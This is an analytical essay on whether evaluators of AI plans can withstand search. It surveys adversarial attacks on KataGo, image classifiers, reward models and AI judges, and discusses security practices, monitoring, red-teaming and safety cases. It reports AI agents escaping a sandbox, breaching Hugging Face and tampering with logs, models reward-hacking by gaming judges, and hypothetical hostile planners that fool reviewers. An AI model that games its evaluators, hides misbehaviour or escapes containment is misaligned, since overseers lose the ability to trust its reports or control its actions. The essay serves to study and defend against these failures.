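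Developers know more about ordinary use than anyone else, and OpenAI's published assessment is that Astra is an improvement on Sol, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so. METR, which has less of an interest, judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the level of self-improvement risk that OpenAI calls critical. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat it as formal oversight.) But METR's judgement is mostly about what Sol can do. METR considers limited ability a more important barrier to disaster than good intentions at present, and expects that to change as models improve. A low risk rating based mostly on limited ability gives little reassurance about how a stronger model with the same tendencies would behave.

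METR also finds some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaves, because if OpenAI can detect cheating and clumsy cover-ups, it would probably also detect a systematic attempt to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train models on their written reasoning, since such training would push them to disguise it. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The investigator's Planned Obsolescence essay calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

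A critic could fairly object that this makes the worry impossible to refute, since bad behaviour counts as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of concealment. Herley made the same complaint about security advice. The reply must be that honest improvement and better hiding would leave different traces somewhere, even if not in the behaviour that testers see. METR says the usual tests before release can't tell the two apart, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

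## Whether evaluators can be made to withstand search

A model that searches for flaws in its evaluator does no harm if there are none to find. If developers could build sound evaluators, or ones whose flaws are too hard to find, they could make the worst-case assumption and still get useful work from a strong optimizer. If they can't, that is a reason to limit the search, for instance with the caps on selection described earlier.

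Nobody has built a sound evaluator of open-ended plans, so the evidence comes from other systems that people have tried to defend. These systems can be usefully compared by the resources an attacker needs relative to the defender.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go seems like an easy game to build a robust system for. The rules are exact, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and they learn by playing against copies of themselves, so they have faced an opponent throughout training.

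Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary, a second program, only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary had access to the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not to the network's internal numbers. The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early. A hand-written rule stopped this completely, so they trained another adversary against the patched program.

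Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move, which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary was so bad at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into one particular blunder, the loss of a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often changed only one move before it lost the group.

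People had played against KataGo and studied its games since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none had exploited this weakness. It was an edge case in Yudkowsky's sense, too rare to show up in ordinary play, but a search could find it.

Giving KataGo more search steps per move helped only a little. With 10 million steps per move, over 2,000 times as many as before, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. A single move at that setting takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

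KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

The retrained KataGo of December 2023 lost 65% of games to an updated adversary at 4,096 search steps. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that the loss rate fell to 27% at 65,536 steps. The developer also added positions from the new attacks, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps. The researchers also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

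For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against earlier adversaries. A new adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions still beat it in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but only 4% at 4,096.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the design. The new program lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. It even lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. Similarly, the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately but made the same mistakes.

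| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds, against a new adversary | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

In every row the attacker used much less compute than the defender. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that far more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. No newer public study seems to show a Go program withstanding freshly trained adversaries.

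Tseng and colleagues did find it easy to defend against any fixed attack. Fixing known flaws may therefore be enough for the company with the planner and the reviewer if the planner has stopped learning from the reviewer's verdicts. But a planner that the company retrains after every fix is more like a new adversary.

### Nine thousand papers on image classifiers

Researchers have worked on the same problem in image recognition for longer. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls a paper from about ten years earlier, which showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier give any answer. His example is a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people can barely see, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

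Researchers responded with more than 9,000 papers. Carlini spent years showing that proposed defences didn't work, and in the talk he breaks one that had recently appeared at a leading security conference. Its classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images, and on 5% after he changed one character in the evaluation. The best defences have held up better. In 2020, record accuracy under a standard attack was rising steadily enough that Carlini could imagine it reaching 90% within a few years, but it levelled off.

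This happened even though image defences are unusually easy to test. An attacker can use the same gradient descent that trained the classifier, but adjust the picture instead of the network to make errors more likely. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model.

He warned his audience of alignment researchers that they could spend ten years the same way without results. Their goals are also harder to write down. "Classify this image correctly" has a clear meaning, but nobody has a formula that equals one whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and zero otherwise. He advised them to choose problems where solving adversarial examples (inputs chosen to cause a mistake) isn't one part of the task, because "if it is, you're going to lose."

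Carlini admits that his field may have set itself too hard a problem by assuming an attacker with full access to the model who could alter any pixel. He defends studying the worst case on the grounds that if a deliberate attacker can't make a model fail, chance won't either. He is right, but an attack that succeeds with full access doesn't show that a training process, or a planner that receives only the evaluator's verdicts, would find the same flaw. Pope could accept all the results on image classifiers and still argue that training rarely searches for adversarial examples.

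### Reward models and AI judges

Training puts direct pressure on reward models and AI judges because it rewards whatever they score highly. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the final answer. The models looked sensible in ordinary tests, where rewording a mathematical solution rarely changed its score by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

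The researchers then trained a small language model to get high scores on competition problems. With one reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never went above 4%. With another, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This scored well because the reward model was built to find the first wrong step, and the sentence contained none.

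Flaws in the evaluators account for the high scores but only part of the low accuracy, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to solve many of these problems whatever reward it gets.

Size gave some protection against a more direct attack, in which an optimizer chose text to add to flawed solutions. On problems the optimizer hadn't used, the attack raised the average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model from 0.31 to 0.92, but it raised the average from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family only from 0.32 to 0.39. The attack failed completely against a third model, also with 7 billion parameters. Each test used only eight problems, however, and the third model later gave full marks to the empty sentence, so an evaluator that withstands one kind of search can still fail immediately under another.

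Having a judge reason before it scores might help more than making it larger. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that first write out their reasoning, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger model provided the "gold" scores that the smaller judges learned to predict. After training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold model about equally well on a fixed set of examples.

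The two kinds of judge performed very differently once the researchers trained language models against them. With the judges that didn't reason, the gold score fell as the judge's score rose, which is the familiar pattern. The reasoning judges withstood the search by the usual measure, because the gold score rose along with the judge's score. Models trained against judges that reasoned for longer also got higher gold scores.

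When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to fool the gold model as well. One model, with 8 billion parameters, learned to give a type of answer that judges rated very highly even though it did not do what the user had asked. On a public creative writing test judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this model beat the comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much more capable systems, although it had trained against a judge with only 4 billion parameters. The researchers had seen this behaviour in early trials, so they had already added a rule to the judges' instructions against answers designed to win high scores.

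This is worse than an evaluator that fails visibly. In Gao's experiments, a developer can tell when to stop because the gold score falls. Here every automatic score improved, and people noticed the problem only by reading the answers.

Tests with fixed attacks can make a strong judge look safer than it would be under search. In *SLMJury* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% accurate under six different sets of instructions, including one that told it to be lenient. Weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when told to be lenient, and longer reasoning could make them easier to influence. However, the tests did not include a search for the instructions that would most change the strong judge's verdicts.

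Attacks that people had designed to work did much better. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that many of the 15 attacks it tested succeeded across tasks and models. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), some attacks in that study succeeded every time against certain smaller models. Judges of text tasks such as translation were much easier to fool than judges of mathematics and logic. Rewording a judge's instructions could change its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. This gives developers an easy way to improve a judge, but it also suggests that a good result may be fragile.

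Some repairs help evaluators withstand search. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), researchers trained reward models on attacks. Language models trained to score well on them drifted less from their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their answers. *HARVE* (2026) presents 1,203 pairs of good and deceptive answers on which eight reward models had severe failures of particular kinds. Its remedy, removing the part of the final scoring step that responds to such tricks, improved robustness without retraining the model.

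Liu and colleagues' result, however, makes an AI judge's preference weak evidence that a repair has worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises a similar problem with measuring attacks. When an AI judge decides whether an attack has succeeded, a higher success rate may mean only that the attack is better at fooling the judge.

### People as reviewers

Much less is known about how well human reviewers withstand search, but they can be fooled. In one well-known case, people judged a simulated robot hand from video and rewarded it for grasping an object when it only appeared to do so. This happened without leniency by the reviewers or any intent to deceive by the robot, because training reinforced whatever behavior the reviewers approved.

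People can still be useful, though, because their weaknesses differ from those of AI evaluators. Amateurs beat the Go adversary that defeated KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues say that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. The researchers who read the answers in Liu's experiment saw what two capable AI judges had missed. In the British test described earlier, a human maintainer refused malicious code despite pressure from several invented people.

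An attacker can't copy a person and test a million plans on the copy overnight. This limits the search for a plan that fools the person, although an attacker might practise on an AI model trained to imitate that person's judgements. A person's slowness also limits how many plans they can review, which is largely why companies use AI reviewers.

### Why some ciphers last

Cryptography is the best evidence that a defence can withstand very strong search. Its early record was at least as bad as that of image classifiers. In the Second World War, codebreakers on both sides read many of their enemies' messages. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, had been broken by 1999, mainly because its keys were too short. But cryptographers still consider its 2001 replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), secure in practice after 25 years of trying to break it.

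Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none to the defender's. The older standard, DES, has 56-bit keys, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7 × 10^16. AES keys have at least 128 bits. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in a day would need 2^72 days, or about 10^19 years, to try every 128-bit key. In the Go experiments, by contrast, the defender had to do more work than the attacker.

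Part of the explanation is that the goal is precise. Roughly, nobody without the key should be able to tell the cipher's output from random shuffling, even after choosing many inputs and seeing the outputs. Everyone can agree on whether an attack has succeeded, so 25 years of failure by experts is evidence that AES is secure, though no one has proved it.

But a precise goal can't be the whole explanation, because Go has one too. So does the usual image problem, where the label should stay the same when the pixels barely change. The cipher is also small. Its designers chose a few simple operations that specialists can analyse one by one, whereas KataGo's evaluation of positions is spread over a large network that nobody designed by hand. Size also explains why people can build a perfect program for noughts and crosses, where a computer can check every game, but not for Go, which has about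 10^172 possible positions.

Cipher designers also have more freedom than designers of image classifiers. A cipher only has to scramble messages in a way that the key can reverse, so its designers can pick whatever scrambling is hardest to attack. An image classifier has to agree with people about which images show cats, so its designers can't replace the concept of a cat with one that is easier to defend.

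Even a sound cipher protects only against the attacks its security definition covers. It does not protect against a stolen key or the simple design and management mistakes that Anderson and Needham described.

### What it costs to tolerate a liar

Worst-case design can require surprisingly few extra resources when the problem is precisely defined. Suppose the company stores its record of approved plans on several machines, which must agree on whether a plan was approved. Up to f of them may fail. Messages can be delayed for an unknown time before the network recovers, a condition called partial synchrony, so a slow machine looks the same as a dead one.

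If up to f of n machines may fail, the system can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the other f may never come. Any two groups of n − f machines share at least n − 2f members. If failed machines merely stop, one shared member is enough to prevent the two groups from reaching opposite decisions, since a working machine won't confirm both. So n − 2f must be at least 1, and the system needs at least 2f + 1 machines.

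A machine under an attacker's control might send one group a message that the plan was approved and the other a message that it wasn't. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault. To guarantee that the two groups share at least one machine the attacker doesn't control, they must have at least f + 1 members in common. So n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which means the company needs at least 3f + 1 machines.

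To survive one failure, the company needs three machines under the milder assumption and four under the worst-case one. As the number of failures it must survive grows, the increase in machines approaches 50%. In return, the company doesn't have to predict what a compromised machine will do.

But the guarantee holds only if at most f machines are faulty. If all four machines run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw may take over all four. Four copies of one AI reviewer have the same problem, and using different models may not solve it, since the results on Go and on AI judges show that an attack on one system can work on another. The guarantee also covers only agreement, so it would still be met if four honest reviewers all approved an empty backup.

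### Which of these a plan reviewer resembles

Some of the reviewer's questions are close to the cryptographic case. After staff restore a backup on a separate machine, a program can compare hashes of the restored database and the original. An empty backup will fail this check however well the planner describes it. The company still has to trust the program and the machine it runs on, but both can be small enough for people to examine.

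Most of what the company wants a reviewer to judge, however, involves questions about an open-ended world, such as whether a plan is sensible, whether it leaves staff able to undo a mistake, and whether it does something nobody asked for. No short definition covers these questions, and replacing them with easier ones would miss some of what matters. In this respect the reviewer resembles an AI judge of creative writing. It is worse off than the Go program KataGo, which at least gets a clear win or loss at the end of each game.

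The boundary between the two kinds of question can move. The stronger results for judges of mathematics and logic suggest that a reviewer is harder to fool when there is something definite to check. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences for AI agents against an attacker that adapts to each one. The most robust defences restricted where the inputs to an agent's actions could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Checking where an input came from is a narrower task than judging whether a text is dangerous, and a program can do it without understanding the text.

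On tasks that remain open-ended, giving the reviewer more capability and thinking time has so far mostly made its flaws harder to find. That may be enough against a planner that makes few attempts and learns little from each. It is much less reassuring when the company trains the planner on the reviewer's scores, because training continues the search after the easily found flaws are gone. In that case, the evidence favours weakening the search over trusting the reviewer to withstand it.

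## Which security practices suit the review of AI plans

A company that weakens the planner's search still has to review the resulting plans. Security engineers would advise it to assume it faces an attacker, which is expensive, while reliability engineers would advise it to count failures, which may miss the worst ones. The right mix depends on why the planner produces bad plans. The company usually doesn't know why, but it can write a threat model for each possible cause and see which precautions would help.

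### Three planners

An erring planner tries to do the job but sometimes gets it wrong. An approval-seeking planner has learned to write whatever the reviewer scores highly and has no other goal. A hostile planner aims to gain control of the network, so it needs the reviewer to miss something.

| | Erring planner | Approval-seeking planner | Hostile planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Do the job the company asked for | Get the reviewer's approval | Control the network, which requires the reviewer to fail |
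| Knowledge of the reviewer | None that it uses | Whatever past scores have taught it | Everything it can find, including instructions, logs and old verdicts |
| Attempts | One plan per job | Every plan scored in training, plus drafts and resubmissions | Many private drafts, but perhaps only one real attempt |
| Feedback | Corrections from staff | A score or verdict on each plan | Verdicts, plus any sign of what the overseers noticed |

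Any of these planners could produce an empty backup, whether through a slip, a habit or sabotage, but they respond differently to being caught. Suppose the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful plan. If the company answers every rejection by asking for another plan, a planner that keeps submitting harmful ones has an 88% chance of getting one through within 20 attempts. If staff stop the planner and investigate after the first harmful plan they catch, that chance falls to 10%. However, if the reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of honest plans, the stricter rule would halt an erring planner about once every 100 jobs.

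The company has most control over the feedback, and it can keep the reviewer's scores out of the planner's training. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a related warning that a developer who uses a monitor as a training signal may teach the model to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. But if the company withholds the scores, it can no longer use them to improve the planner.

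### Telling engineers to think like attackers

Filling in the hostile planner's column takes imagination, and security people tell engineers to get it by thinking like an attacker. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, considers this bad advice for most of them. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he compares it to telling people to think like a professional chef. Most people have no idea how a chef plans a menu or cooks a hundred dinners in an hour, and most engineers know as little about how attackers approach a problem. In a follow-up on the same blog, *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"*, he adds that security people have been urging this for years and "it hasn't helped".

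Shostack prefers to start from something engineers do know, which is their own design. They draw a diagram of the system and go through it with a method called "STRIDE per element". STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, and the engineers consider which of them apply to each part of the diagram. For the plan review, they might ask:

- **Spoofing:** could text in a customer's document pass for an instruction from staff?
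- **Tampering:** could anyone change a plan after the reviewer has approved it?
- **Repudiation:** could the planner erase the evidence of what it did?
- **Information disclosure:** can the planner read the reviewer's instructions?
- **Denial of service:** could a flood of plans leave the reviewer too little time for each?
- **Elevation of privilege:** could an approved plan give the planner's account new permissions?

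An engineer can answer all of these questions without a theory of the planner's motives. They are most useful against the hostile planner, which might try any of these routes, but they also block some shortcuts that an approval-seeking planner could stumble on. The checklist protects the systems around the reviewer better than it protects the reviewer's judgement. A plan with an empty backup might pass every item, because the reviewer can misjudge a plan even if nobody has impersonated anyone or altered anything.

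John Kelsey, a former security consultant, defended the old advice in a comment. He thinks its main purpose is to stop designers from looking for reasons why attacks are impossible. He often found major problems by sitting with a designer and asking why he couldn't do this or that. The designer usually knew enough to find the attack but hadn't looked for one. Neither Kelsey nor Shostack offers measurements, and they are partly talking about different people. Shostack doesn't object to the phrase among security specialists, only to expecting the same of every software engineer. A company could follow both by giving its engineers the checklist and having someone like Kelsey question them.

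### Removing assumptions and listing permitted actions

Removing an assumption can help with any of the planners, because it works regardless of why a plan was bad. If staff restore the backup before they delete the old database, they will notice a bad copy, whether the planner cut it short by mistake or left it empty to save time. A hostile planner is harder to stop this way, since it can make a perfect backup and do its damage elsewhere.

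Overseers can treat the planner's records in the same way. Investigators who rely on an agent's logs assume that the agent hasn't tampered with them, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack sometimes did. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends keeping transcripts in storage where records can't be edited once written. Investigators then no longer have to assume that the logs are intact, although they still need to understand them.

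Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI also recommends listing the actions that are permitted instead of those that are forbidden. A forbidden list requires the company to foresee every harmful action, while a permitted list blocks anything nobody thought of until an operator approves it. Omissions from a permitted list are also easier to notice. Work stops and somebody complains if a useful action is missing, whereas staff may not learn that a forbidden list lacks a harmful action until the planner uses it. So a permitted list partly avoids the problem that Herley described, because staff can see when it is too strict.

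A list of permitted commands helps less when the harm comes from how commands are combined. A planner with 100 permitted commands can arrange them into 10 billion different five-step plans, far too many to check. Copying a database and deleting the original may both be on the list, but the company still loses its data if the planner deletes the original before the copy is finished. The approval-seeking planner's empty backup also uses a permitted command, but on the wrong folder. Lists of permitted commands are therefore most useful for limiting what a hostile planner could gain if a reviewer approves its plan by mistake.

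OpenAI has adopted a simple rule of this kind. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the responsible approach, given the present state of alignment and monitoring, is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Under this rule, engineers don't have to predict which websites a model might misuse, but they still have to enforce the rule correctly. In September 2026, a model reached the live internet during training because of a network misconfiguration, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

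### Outside attacks and the presumption of failure

Security designers ask outsiders to break their work, partly because different people notice different things. Another reason, according to Yudkowsky, is that some designers can't imagine wanting their own scheme to fail. His example is the inventor of a hopelessly weak cipher who, when asked what could go wrong, worries that the cipher is so strong that anyone who loses the password will never recover the data.

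DeepMind's researchers recommend keeping the red team, which attacks the defences, separate from the people who build them, to reduce shared blind spots. They discuss this mainly for human misuse but expect to test defences against misaligned models in a similar way. They would also give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser thresholds, because a real attacker may put in much more effort.

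To see why the advantages matter, suppose a defence stops all but one in 100,000 attacks. A red team that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through, so it will probably report that the defence is sound. An attacker who makes a million attempts is almost certain to succeed. If the designers loosen the defence for the test so that one attack in 1,000 gets through, the red team's chance rises to 63%. The designers still have to work out what a success against the loosened defence implies about the real one. DeepMind's researchers say that relating such results to overall risk needs more research.

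A company can test its reviewer realistically against an approval-seeking planner by training a copy of the planner against the reviewer and having people read the plans that score best. Researchers found the weaknesses in Go programs and AI judges in much the same way. A hostile planner is harder to imitate. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or escape their security boundaries, which at least matches the attacker's ability. However, if those models were hostile, they would have a reason to hide some of the flaws they found. Red teams are least useful for an erring planner, because they concentrate on cases it would seldom reach.

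The company also has to decide when to stop presuming that a new review scheme is flawed. If the planner merely makes mistakes, a long run of ordinary jobs without a serious one is a good reason to trust the scheme. If the planner is approval-seeking, that evidence holds only until the next round of training on the reviewer's scores. If it is hostile, good behaviour on ordinary jobs is hardly evidence at all. In the meantime, the company can use an unproven scheme, but only for jobs that staff can reverse.

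### What reliability practice still supplies

Companies that adopt these practices still need to test the planner on representative jobs. These tests measure how often a planner fails through ordinary error, and a company needs that base rate to work out how many plans it can safely compare. The tests also show whether a precaution blocks too much honest work.

Evaluations are limited by their size. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. This can happen even if the planner isn't searching for anything.

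Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps before restoring limited access.

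OpenAI later replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test is useful, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the attack and knew what to look for. In Go, too, known attacks were easier to defend against than new ones. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how well the system would detect a model that had studied it.

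Redundancy also remains useful if the layers fail for different reasons. A test restore, a restricted account and a human reader work better together than two copies of one reviewer. Yudkowsky adds that no extra layer should make the whole system harder to understand.

### Where Google DeepMind draws the line

DeepMind researchers including Rohin Shah and Alex Turner use intent to decide which practices apply. They divide risks into four areas according to who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. In mistakes, the AI doesn't know that its actions will cause harm. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, no one of which is at fault.

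The researchers propose different safeguards for misalignment and mistakes. For misalignment, the developer first tries to train a model with acceptable goals, then treats it as an "untrusted insider" anyway, with limited access and constant monitoring. They leave mistakes to standard safety engineering, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. For such cases they suggest more capable AI, automatic checks on its actions, gradual deployment and keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes situations. They set mistakes outside the paper's scope because ordinary safety practices already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect the same practices to work for AI.

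The erring planner clearly belongs under mistakes and the hostile one under misalignment. The approval-seeking planner is harder to place, but it probably belongs under misalignment too, because the researchers define the term broadly enough to include a model that acts on an "instinctive" bias from training or makes no attempt to hide what it does. The security practices would therefore apply to it, even though "adversary" is a strong word for such a planner.

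That is the right result, but the definition depends on what the AI knows, which nobody can observe directly. If staff mistook a planner that seeks approval for one that makes errors, they would test it on typical plans and rely on a failure rate that further training could make out of date. It would be easier to ask whether anything rewards the planner for getting bad plans approved. The company can partly answer that from its records, since it knows which scores it used in training and how many plans it compares.

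People on both sides of the dispute over the security comparison have reasons to object to DeepMind's division. Pope doesn't expect ordinary training to produce an opponent, so he would see treating every model as an untrusted insider as usually unnecessary. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents, and if they are right, DeepMind's researchers have excluded an important kind of failure.

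Yudkowsky would find DeepMind's approach too lax. DeepMind's researchers say it only has to withstand AI systems that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not arbitrarily capable ones. They are counting on AI abilities to grow without large sudden jumps, so that developers can find their wrong assumptions through testing. An AI that is safe only because it is still too weak to do harm would fail Arbital's Omni Test, whatever its developers planned for its successors.

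Two of DeepMind's areas, misalignment and misuse, are also in tension. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A planner that faithfully follows instructions will also follow those of a criminal who gains access to it. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid increasing this risk, but a company that made its planner more obedient would still need to control who gives it instructions.

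### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has taken its main idea, the safety case, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is hard to assess as rigorously as an aircraft, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

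The guidelines fit more than one view of the model's intent. Some address approval-seeking. As The Indian Express reports, developers should check their training tasks for opportunities to cheat, penalise models that exploit them, and keep automatic graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise its thoughts. Other guidelines would make sense for a hostile model, such as tracking whether models recognise tests, having models from the training run attack the sandbox, and setting up alerts that can pause a run automatically.

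IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes proposed rules that would let each of several senior managers veto a training run and would tie their performance reviews to how well they handle safety. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating data or grading answers, because a misaligned model could otherwise corrupt the training of the next one.

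OpenAI relies on these safeguards to different degrees at different stages. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the company's later account of risk management extends to deployment. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment becomes more important as models gain wider access. This is hard to avoid with a useful product, but it means OpenAI depends most on alignment when the model has the most opportunity to do harm.

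In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusts their reliance on lists of risks, which omit whatever their makers failed to imagine. He also wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model strategically gives up. This rule would be especially useful against a hostile planner, because a blocked attempt may be the only warning its overseers get.

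thezvi also quotes Sean Heelan, who objects to OpenAI's starting point. In Heelan's view, OpenAI assumes that its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents, when it should guarantee that training won't interfere with other people's systems and go ahead only on that condition. If a guarantee makes training difficult, that is the company's problem. thezvi would accept some damage if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but not if it might be unlimited. This is the online shop's reasoning about fraud, with the same limit.

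Other critics doubt that safety cases can work at all. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually make their argument for a stated environment and for intended use, leaving out contrived situations and deliberate attacks. A planner that searches for ways past its reviewer can create the situations that such an argument leaves out. Clymer values safety cases for making researchers think more clearly, but according to the article that quotes him, asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage motivated reasoning. Kelsey had noticed the same habit in designers who kept looking for reasons why nobody could attack their systems.

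Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a stricter scheme, in which a company must stop development if outside auditors find its argument unconvincing. He says that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to approve weak arguments, so that companies carry on as before with a stamp of approval. He also sees a risk in being too strict, since a long pause could delay the benefits of AI or let an adversary build it first. As a stopgap, he prefers a fixed limit, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research, which regulators could enforce without judging a safety argument.

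InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far surpassed what people can understand. For the first such limit, OpenAI proposes criteria based on whether people can still monitor the models. Under such criteria, a planner could fail because no reviewer could follow its plans, even if it made no errors, did not seek approval and meant no harm.
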